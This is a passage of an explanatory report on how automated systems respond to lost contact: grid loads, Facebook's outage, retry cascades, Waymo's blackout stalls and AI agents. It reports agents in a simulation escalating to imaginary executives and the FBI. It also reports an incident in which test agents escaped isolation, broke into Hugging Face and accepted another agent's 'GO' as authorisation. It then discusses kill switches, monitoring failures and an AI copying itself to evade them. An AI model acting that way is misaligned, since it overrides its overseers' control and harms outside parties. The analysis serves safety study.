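NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, investigated the 2024 event. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned grid operators and planners that data centres and cryptocurrency mines could disconnect in large numbers during ordinary faults. NERC had difficulty going further because its standards apply only to companies registered with it, which are mostly grid companies and generators rather than their customers. Bauer's presentation listed as unresolved whether large customers should have to register and whether the standards needed changing.

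In September 2025 NERC issued a formal recommendation on how grid companies should study, connect and operate large loads. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* says the companies had to acknowledge it by 16 September and respond in full by 28 January 2026. A Level 2 recommendation obliges companies to report what they are doing, but does not set a binding standard for how data centres behave.

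In March 2026, PJM's presentation *NERC Lessons Learned* (2026) still said only that connection requirements "may need updates" for new kinds of load. The presentation, which also covered sudden drops in demand from cryptocurrency mines, added that the improvements under discussion were unlikely to help with faults affecting several phases of a line at once. The largest loss yet occurred four months later. Studies of the collective response and warnings about it had evidently not changed the settings on enough of the equipment.

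The delay is understandable because a data centre's owner pays for damaged computers and interrupted service, while a sudden disconnection mostly affects the rest of the grid. An owner who makes the equipment more tolerant takes on some risk for everyone else's benefit. Similarly, the person who chooses a loss-of-contact response often considers only one machine, and someone else has to deal with what happens when the whole fleet responds.

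### Orders that vanish from a market

Stock and futures exchanges use a rule called cancel on disconnect. A trading firm's computers and the exchange send each other regular signals, called heartbeats, and if the firm goes silent, the exchange cancels its waiting orders. This protects a firm that can no longer see the market, since faster traders could otherwise take advantage of its outdated prices. Some exchanges may let firms choose whether the rule applies, or leave some orders in place, such as those meant to last several days. But if a shared network or data centre fails, the orders of many firms could disappear together. With fewer orders waiting, ordinary trades would move prices further, and other firms' programs might respond by withdrawing too. Cancellation also leaves a firm's existing holdings untouched, so a firm may still hold shares it bought but lose the order that would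 have limited its risk. This sequence is inferred from how the rules work and does not describe a particular crash.

### Responses that cut further links

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than five hours on 4 October 2021. A loss-of-contact response in Facebook's name servers, the computers that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, partly caused the outage.

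ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* traces the start of the outage to a faulty command that an engineer issued during maintenance. The tools that should have blocked the command failed to do so, and it cut the connections between the company's data centres. The name servers then lost contact with the data centres. A name server that could not reach a data centre was set to withdraw its own BGP announcements, the messages networks use to share which addresses they can deliver traffic to. This made the name servers unreachable from outside.

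That rule works well for an isolated fault. If one name server has a bad connection, it should stop taking queries so that they go to a healthy server elsewhere. This time every name server had lost the same connection, so they all followed the rule and stopped taking queries. The servers were still running, but no other network could find them.

*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, a company that answers address queries for the public. All times are in UTC.

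| Time | What Cloudflare observed |
|---|---|
| About 15:40 | A burst of routing changes from Facebook |
| About 15:50 | The name facebook.com stopped working |
| 15:58 | Engineers noticed that the routes to Facebook's name servers had gone |
| About 21:00 | Facebook began announcing routes again |
| 21:20 | The name worked again |

The withdrawal was meant to steer users away from a fault, but it probably made the repair harder, because Facebook's engineers also relied on domain names to reach their own tools. People could not have used Facebook even if its name servers had stayed reachable, because the data centres were cut off.

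Facebook had to send staff to the data centres. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* quotes Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, as saying that the buildings were "hard to get into" and the equipment difficult to modify even from inside. The company had designed these obstacles to keep intruders out, but they also delayed its own staff.

The effects spread beyond Facebook because apps that got no answer repeated their queries, and people reloaded pages or restarted apps. Address servers around the world were soon handling 30 times as many queries as usual, according to Martinho and Strickx. Cloudflare had enough spare capacity to answer most queries in under 10 milliseconds, so the cascade largely stopped there. A smaller company with little spare capacity could have failed under the same surge, causing its own customers' apps to start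 retrying.

Bringing Facebook back was also risky. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and Janardhan said that suddenly reversing such a drop could endanger anything from electrical systems to caches, which store recently used data to reduce the load on the main databases. The company had practised recovering from large outages, and it restored its services gradually.

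### Retries that outlast the fault

Facebook's caution makes sense because some systems stay broken after the original problem is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a surge in traffic, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, quotes the paper's argument that the loop is the root cause, since many triggers can lead to the same state.

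Lost contact can easily start a cascade because machines that lose their link at the same time will often try to reconnect at the same time. Suppose 12,000 machines call a controller at once. It can accept 500 a second, so it could reconnect all of them in 24 seconds. But any machine still waiting after ten seconds gives up and calls again. By then the controller has accepted 5,000 machines, and the other 7,000 make new calls, which join the queue behind the ones they abandoned.

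If the controller answers calls in order and can't tell which ones the machines have abandoned, it spends the next 14 seconds answering abandoned calls. By the time it reaches the second round, the machines have abandoned those calls too. The controller works at full capacity indefinitely, and the 7,000 machines never reconnect. Any machine with a timer running will also carry out its loss-of-contact response, even though the link has been working all along.

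*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model with the same weakness. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client that gets no answer repeats its request every four steps. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests kept growing even though new demand had fallen back to 30.

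In the model, whether the server recovers depends on how many requests a surge leaves in the queue. If the surge leaves 100, a new request waits about three steps, which is too short to trigger a retry. The server clears the queue at a net rate of five requests per step and catches up after 20 steps. If the surge leaves 200, a new request waits almost six steps, long enough that each client sends its request at least twice. The server soon receives 60 requests per step but can handle only 35, so it never catches up.

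Farahbakhsh and colleagues think overload is a symptom of the problem, not its cause. In their account, each component behaves in a way that would stabilise it if it were alone. The client repeats its request to get an answer, and the server answers every request it receives. Together, these behaviours keep the system unstable if the server gives repeated requests the same priority as new ones. To support this, they show that giving new requests priority can prevent the failure without adding capacity.

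Their broader definition also covers failures that involve no overload. They describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, partly because of the automatic manager that was supposed to keep it steady. A fleet of machines could similarly lose and regain contact over and over, with each recovery setting off the next loss.

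Publicly reported cases are uncommon but serious. Huang (2022) found 21 metastable failures in more than 600 published incident reports, most commonly lasting between four and ten hours. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations, helped trigger about 45%, and load spikes helped trigger about 35%. The share of all incidents that are metastable could be higher than 21 in 600, because companies publish reports on only some of their failures and may not identify the loop.

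Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that engineers often have to restart a system or cut off its communications to end such a failure. This prolongs the outage for a website, but for machines set to act when they lose contact, cutting communications could trigger more of the responses that caused the failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable.

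### How far a cascade spreads

A simple formula gives a sense of how large a cascade might become. Suppose each response sets off m further responses on average. One initial response leads to m more, those lead to m², and so on. If m is below 1, the average total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

| Further responses set off by each (m) | Average total from one initial response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
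| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | Limited only by the size of the system |

The total rises steeply as m approaches 1. If each machine affects ten others and each of those has an 8% chance of responding, m is 0.8. Increasing the chance to 9.5% brings m to 0.95 and quadruples the average size of the cascade. A small change in a timeout or a slightly busier network could raise the chance by that much.

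A shared trigger makes the cascade even larger. If one outage makes 1,000 machines respond at once and m is 0.8, the expected total is about 5,000 responses, provided the system is large enough that the responses don't overlap.

Chance variation around the average can also make a system's past a poor guide to its risk. Suppose the number of further responses each response sets off follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. With m at 0.95, about 39% of initial responses would set off nothing, and a few would set off hundreds. With m at 1.2, a cascade could run through the whole system, but the effects of about 69% of initial responses would die out by chance. An operator who saw two out of three disturbances die out might conclude that the system was safe.

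In practice, m changes as a cascade proceeds. In the example with ten servers, m was low while there was spare capacity and rose with each removal. It can also fall, as when Cloudflare's capacity absorbed the extra queries. The formula shows why m should be kept well below 1, but an engineer would need a model of the actual system to estimate m.

### Cascades among AI agents

No AI agent had a reported role in the German, Virginian or Facebook failures. These failures are good evidence that fixed rules can combine badly, but only indirect evidence about agents that work out their own responses. The argument that AI agents losing contact could cause a cascade therefore rests on analogy, and these incidents can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

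The analogy is close in some respects. Many agents may depend on one company's model or login service, so an outage there would stop them together, as the radio failure stopped Germany's trains. Agents that can switch providers would move their work to another one, perhaps faster than that provider could add capacity. Others might keep retrying. An agent that delegates tasks could leave its helpers without a controller when it stopped.

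It is less clear whether agents would respond alike. Two companies' train radios or inverters follow written settings, which an engineer can compare. Agents built on the same model might all reach the same conclusion about a silent service even though nobody programmed it, or small differences in their tasks might make their responses vary. Researchers could test this by cutting contact for a simulated fleet, counting how many further agents each response disturbs, and repeating the test with agents built on different models. They could then estimate m for the simulation and see whether it rises as the remaining services fill up.

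## Why did robotaxis block San Francisco's streets during a blackout?

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Mission Local (2025) described groups of two to five taxis stopped at street corners in the rain with their lights blinking.

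Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote assistant, a person who does not steer the car. That evening, many cars sent requests, received no prompt answer and waited where they were. The earlier table lists this response as a hold, which is usually one of the mildest.

### From noon to eight o'clock

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends an assistant a request to confirm that it should cross, and waits for the reply.

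The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) wrote one, and SFMTA wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
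| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
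| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco clarified after some news reports said that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion, so dark signals caused only some of them.

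The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true number was considerably higher, because its staff were busy keeping services running and left many incidents unrecorded.

### Uncertainty, slow replies or lost links

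The cars sent requests for help because of uncertainty. Waymo says it introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. But uncertainty alone can't explain the long stops, since a car that gets a quick answer soon moves on.

Waymo attributes the stops to slow replies from its assistants, and this is the best supported explanation. The company says requests surged at about 5 p.m., assistants took longer than usual to respond, and some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited. The city's records give this some independent support. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge for the hotline delays.

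The surge doesn't explain every stopped car. Firefighters had to move a Waymo at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge, although Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. The head of the city's emergency department also said that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately. Some of the early stops may have had other causes, such as traffic.

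Lost links are the least certain of the three. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Waymo has not confirmed this. When the commission asked what caused the stops, the company described slow replies and did not mention lost links. Most of the cars eventually drove on, so they probably had a working link at some point, but a link could have failed for a few minutes and then recovered. Lost links may have prolonged some stops, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

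In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith also raised the possibility that the remote assistants may have replied promptly, but with suggestions that the cars' software rejected as unsafe. Smith labelled this speculation, and Waymo's later account doesn't support it.

A car waiting for an answer receives no reply if the link is down or if every remote assistant is busy. A heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the link is working, would let the car tell these cases apart. It could then wait a little longer if the link is working and look for somewhere to park if the link has failed.

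### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they clear 80 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A new request then has to wait:

600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 minutes

This invented example shows how a modest shortage of assistants can cause a long delay. The assistants can handle 80% of the requests, but a car that joins the queue after half an hour still waits 7.5 minutes. Ten more assistants would have kept the queue from growing, and so would avoiding a fifth of the requests.

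The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 60 a minute after the first half hour, the assistants need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog of 600. This could be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Another is that cars heading back to a depot still had to cross dark intersections.

The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but waiting cars don't reach new intersections, so a longer queue means fewer new requests. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each moving car requests help once every ten minutes. The queue stops growing once 200 cars are waiting, because the other 800 make 80 requests a minute, which is the rate at which requests are answered. The wait is then 2.5 minutes. If the blackout spreads and each moving car requests help every five minutes, the queue stops growing only when 600 cars, more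 than half the fleet, are stopped and waiting. The wait is again 7.5 minutes.

This calculation cannot be done for the night of the blackout because Waymo has not published how many remote assistants were working when the requests surged, or how long each request took. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing on 2 March, says the company had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or one for every 43 cars.

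### Safe for one car, unsafe for a city

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car in a minimal risk condition must be in a "stable, stopped condition" but doesn't have to leave the traffic lane. A car stopped at an intersection with its hazard lights on could meet this definition, even if an ambulance can't get past.

The waiting cars may not have been in a minimal risk condition, since they had not given up their trips. Under the industry standard, a level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that waits for assistance by pausing in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. For four years he has urged the people who write the standard to set a minimum requirement for a minimal risk condition.

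One stopped car may add little risk, but hundreds stopped at the same time can be dangerous. Suppose each stopped car has a 0.5% chance of delaying an emergency vehicle. An engineer who looks at one car might accept that risk, but 600 stopped cars would cause three such delays on average. The real risk could rise faster than the number of stopped cars, because an emergency driver can usually avoid a blocked street by taking the next one, but not if both are blocked.

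The cars also stopped when the city especially needed clear streets. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. that day, 58% more than average, as people got stuck in lifts and building alarms went off. Its dispatch records show three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work: the car at the substation, the one that held up the ambulance, and one that blocked a fire crew. In the last case, dispatchers messaged driverless car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., telling them to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked Grant Avenue completely, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo.

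### A failure of management or of design?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had waited because it usually let passengers finish their trips and because the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. These are understandable reasons for a delay, but the company let almost an hour pass between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the invented example above, an hour would have built a queue of 1,200 if requests had kept arriving at the same rate.

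Koopman's view fits the evidence that the cars could usually cross intersections with dark signals. But management wasn't the only cause, since engineers had decided when a car should ask for help and where it should wait. If the cars had pulled over after two minutes without a reply, they would have blocked fewer streets, even with the same shortage of assistants.

Smith suggested that part of the trouble might lie in treating each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Photographs showed some robotaxis blocking others. If three are stuck in a line, helping the last one first achieves nothing because the cars ahead still block it. An assistant would need to know which car to free first, and a queue that handles requests in order of arrival doesn't show that. Smith was writing from outside Waymo and did not establish how its queue worked.

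### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff could react sooner. It could also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there would treat dark signals as part of the outage and send fewer requests for confirmation. In the queue example, this is equivalent to cutting requests by a fifth. The drawback is that an assistant will no longer catch some of the mistakes that the checks were meant to prevent.

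The company later told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say how many staff it had added or commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, which two city departments had recommended.

Waymo kept the number of stops confidential at a state hearing on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the figure three weeks later, but the city still lacks the location and duration of each stop, which it wants for emergency planning.

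SFMTA asked the commission to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and that city agencies can test in exercises. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Waymo's technical changes deal mainly with traffic lights that have lost power. They would help less after an earthquake that cut the mobile network and blocked roads, the case that worries Koopman most. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

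### Earlier and later stalls

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a similar problem in San Francisco in August 2023, days after the state allowed it to expand. Some of its cars froze at intersections and others got in the way of emergency crews. Cruise said at the time that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars. If so, this is a clearer example of a weak connection causing problems than the 2025 blackout, but the explanation came from the company itself.

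At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise lost its driverless permits later that year over a different incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos mentioned in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) showed that other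 vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

It is less clear why Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped than why the robotaxis stopped in San Francisco. Police blamed a "system failure" but were still investigating the next day. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service had mentioned network abnormalities, while unnamed industry insiders suggested that a built-in safety response had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be true if the cars lost contact and then stopped as designed, but Baidu had not confirmed either when these reports appeared. China later suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

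### What California requires when the link fails

The California DMV adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. It had published the first draft in August 2024, before the blackout, and revised the text after the blackout. The department's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* contains the rules on communication links for commercial services, and the testing rules add requirements for remote assistants and emergencies.

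| Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|
| Monitor the car and its link continuously, using a redundant network | One power cut could disable both networks |
| Describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades | The company chooses the response |
| Explain how it decides how many assistants must be available | The rules set no minimum number per car |
| Answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds | Staff may be unable to move a car that has lost its link |
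| Tell the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message | A car without a link can't receive the instruction |

A company must also describe how its cars will stop if the driving system fails in a way that endangers people. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* says this should include moving away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". Moving away would reduce the obstruction, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a car that is only waiting for an answer while its driving system works normally.

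Companies now have to report each "immobilization", including whether several of their cars were stuck at once. The term covers a car that stops in an active lane, can't continue by itself and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it. Most of the 1,593 stops on 20 December would not qualify, because the cars eventually drove on. Waymo resolved about 60 by manual retrieval, and some of those would not qualify either, because the cars had parked out of the way of traffic. A regulator who relied only on these reports would miss most of the stops in a similar event.

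The DMV can now also impose milder penalties than suspending a permit. It can order a company to run fewer cars, or to keep them out of certain areas or off the road at certain times, until the company shows that it has fixed a problem.

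## What should AI agents do when nobody answers?

The robotaxis in San Francisco were set to wait where they were when a request went unanswered. An AI agent that asks its user a question and gets no reply may have no such rule, so people have to test it to learn what it tends to do, and few tests have covered this situation.

### Unanswered messages in tests

The best-known examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine business, starting with $500. Each agent had to order from suppliers by email, restock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But every model had runs that went badly wrong.

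Many of these failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although they might arrive later that day. The agent then tried to restock the machine and failed.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated this as a system failure and searched for a support team that did not exist. It told an imaginary executive team that it had tried every channel "without response", then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. In another run, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without sending the goods. The goods had arrived, but after the agent's only check. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second.

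Neither run went wrong because messages went unanswered. In the first, the agent had already made its mistake when its messages got no reply, though it gave the lack of replies as its reason for going to someone more senior. In the second, the agent's complaint that the supplier's reply was evasive shows that the supplier had answered. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again later.

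The agents also kept receiving an automatic message to continue their mission. The message showed that the simulation was still running, but nobody was there to correct the mistake. An agent can therefore be in constant contact with a program and have no contact with a controller.

These are striking examples from a handful of runs, so they can't show how often agents escalate. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

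A real incident provides some evidence about newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on an improvised message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

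The agent was right to pause, but the pause failed because the agent accepted an answer from something without the authority to give one. An agent that waits for permission also needs to check that the permission comes from an authorized source.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that, during training, models increasingly went outside their permitted environment, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. These models had not lost contact with a controller, but the finding suggests that training can teach an agent to treat a broken connection as an obstacle to work around.

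The agents also had tasks they probably couldn't finish. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If nobody is there to clarify the task, only stopping resolves the problem.

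*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting in eight kinds of situation, such as when a user asks for a change to an order but doesn't specify which one. An agent passes if it asks before acting, and fails if it guesses or adds a warning after acting. The test doesn't cover what the agent does if the user never replies.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts choosing its own work once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session, its rules let it inspect the system, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance on the local machine, but not make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes. The session demonstrated a preset policy, so it doesn't show what an agent would do without one.

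No published test seems to isolate the effect of silence on what agents do. Such a test would give agents the same task and the same question to ask, and vary whether the answer came promptly, late or never. It would also have to vary how much harm waiting did, because an agent that always waits would look safe if delay were harmless.

### Why silence is weak evidence of consent

Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance that its user wants an old database deleted, and asks to make sure. There is a 50% chance that the user hasn't seen the question. A user who has seen it replies within an hour 60% of the time if they approve and 90% of the time if they object. An hour of silence then has a probability of 70% if the user approves and 55% if the user objects, so:

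P(approves | silence) = (0.8 × 0.70) ÷ (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.55) ≈ 84%

The hour of silence has raised the estimate by only four percentage points, and deleting the database would still be a mistake about one time in six. At night, when there might be a 90% chance that the user hasn't seen the question, silence would raise the estimate by less than one point. If the deletion can wait until morning, the agent should wait.

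*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a rule that avoids this calculation for the most serious actions. Before an agent makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has specifically authorised, it should pause, state exactly what it is about to do, and ask for explicit approval. Under this rule, an agent that gets no answer may not go ahead.

An agent also needs a plan for unanswered questions. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of agents, the system records each question, who should answer it and which work depends on the answer, and it stops only that work. Before an agent starts waiting, the system checks that the recipient isn't itself waiting for the agent's work, since each could then wait for the other forever. If no answer arrives before the timeout, the question stays open and goes to a supervising agent, which can seek clarification, give the job to another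 agent or drop an outdated requirement. The system never counts a missing answer as an accepted result.

Passing an unanswered question to another agent works well when one agent in a team has stalled, but it can't settle a question that needs a human decision.

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says an assistant should work within an agreed scope that sets out its goals, its permitted side effects and when it must ask. One example is booking a business trip within 24 hours on a budget of $4,000. Every scope must include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same limits. The document also bars the assistant from acting as an enforcer of the law, which would rule out Sonnet's report to the FBI. The July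 incident shows that OpenAI's models don't always behave as the company wants.

Asking too often causes its own problems. Anthropic lists needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault in the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, although it also wants Claude to avoid severe or irreversible harm. If a user answers each question 95% of the time and the agent stops at the first unanswered one, the agent would get through a task with 20 questions without stalling only 36% of the time, compared with 81% for a task with four. An agent that asks only before consequential steps therefore stalls less often, and its user has more reason to take each question seriously.

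### Stopping unless someone checks in

These rules work only if the model follows them or the software around it enforces them. Some proposals would instead stop the AI from outside.

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety experts should discuss dead man's switches more seriously. Such a switch would stop an AI system unless someone checked in to confirm that all was well. In the post's simplest version, a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of AI chips if no operator resets the timer.

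A dead man's switch is attractive mainly because it doesn't rely on detection, which is unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The post also argues that companies might accept a dead man's switch more readily than other measures, since they don't expect it to go off and can reset it if it does.

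But the person who resets the switch still has to detect the problem. In the July incident, agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover their activity came on 19 July. A weekly timer would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI's staff were at work and would have reset it without knowing about the problem. A reset is useful only if it follows a check that could reveal the problem.

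The post gives the example of a switch that goes off after a week without a reset. If staff reset it only when it is about to run out, an AI that seized control at a random moment would have three and a half days on average before it went off. If they reset it every day, the AI would have at least six days. More frequent resets therefore don't make the switch act sooner unless the timer is also shorter.

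Another proposal would build the requirement into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. If nobody renews the licence before it expires, the chip stops, whatever software it is running. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip.

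A licensed chip can stay under its issuer's control even after someone moves it to another building or country. But if a server renews licences automatically, a renewal shows only that the issuer has not withdrawn permission, not that a person knows what the chip is doing.

| Scheme | What someone has to renew | What stops otherwise | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shutdown timer | The agreed scope of the task | The assistant's actions | The model or platform respecting the limit |
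| Timer on a power supply | The timer | Every program on that cluster | A person making a real check before each reset |
| Licensed chip | The chip's licence | Every program on that chip | Chips without the mechanism being too few or too weak to matter |

### Objections to an automatic stop

A stop can leave a dangerous job half done. An agent moving a hospital's records might lose power after deleting the old copies but before checking the new ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* partly addresses this by telling the assistant to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before it takes an irreversible step, for instance by making a backup, trying a dry run and recording how to undo the change. A timer that the agent can read would also help, since an agent with 20 minutes left could avoid starting an hour-long transfer. Neither measure is enough for an agent controlling a physical process such as a chemical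 reaction, where the operator would need a separate system to take over.

If many services depend on the same licence server or AI company, an outage there could stop them all, and other systems might then fail in turn. Longer licences reduce this danger. Suppose chips hold 24-hour licences and renew them every 12 hours. Each chip has at least 12 hours left when the server fails, so a six-hour failure stops none of them. With four-hour licences renewed every two hours, the same failure stops them all. But a chip with a 24-hour licence could keep running for up to a day after the issuer decided to cut it off.

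Services can lose access to a model for political as well as technical reasons. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that US export controls had temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models about a month earlier. A company that depends on one model needs a fallback even if nobody installs a dead man's switch.

An attacker could cause a stop by blocking the renewal messages. This is a serious weakness, but the attacker gains less than one who can trigger a retaliation system, because the result is an interruption rather than a strike. Backup channels would make such an attack harder. A commenter on the LessWrong post worried that a trusted person with access to the switch might blackmail the AI by threatening to let the switch trigger. Requiring several people to agree would reduce one person's power but create more ways for a renewal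 to fail by accident.

The most damaging objection is that a switch has no effect on a copy of the model elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that developers would have to keep the model private and prevent anyone, including the AI, from copying it to equipment without a switch. The commenter argued that if developers could guarantee that, they would probably have solved the larger problem already.

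The post's author replied that cutting off 60% of a model's chips would immediately make it less capable, and asked how it would then copy itself. This reply is weak because a data centre with fewer chips can often run the same model for fewer users, and a copy made before the switch fires would not be affected. Licensed chips are a better answer to the objection, but only if unlicensed chips are scarce, because a copy also needs chips to run on.

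The author accepts that a superintelligent system could defeat any switch people built, and recommends the idea only for the less capable systems that come before it. For those systems, the case is reasonable, because a developer that can no longer reach its system would usually prefer that it had stopped, unless others depended on what it was doing.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

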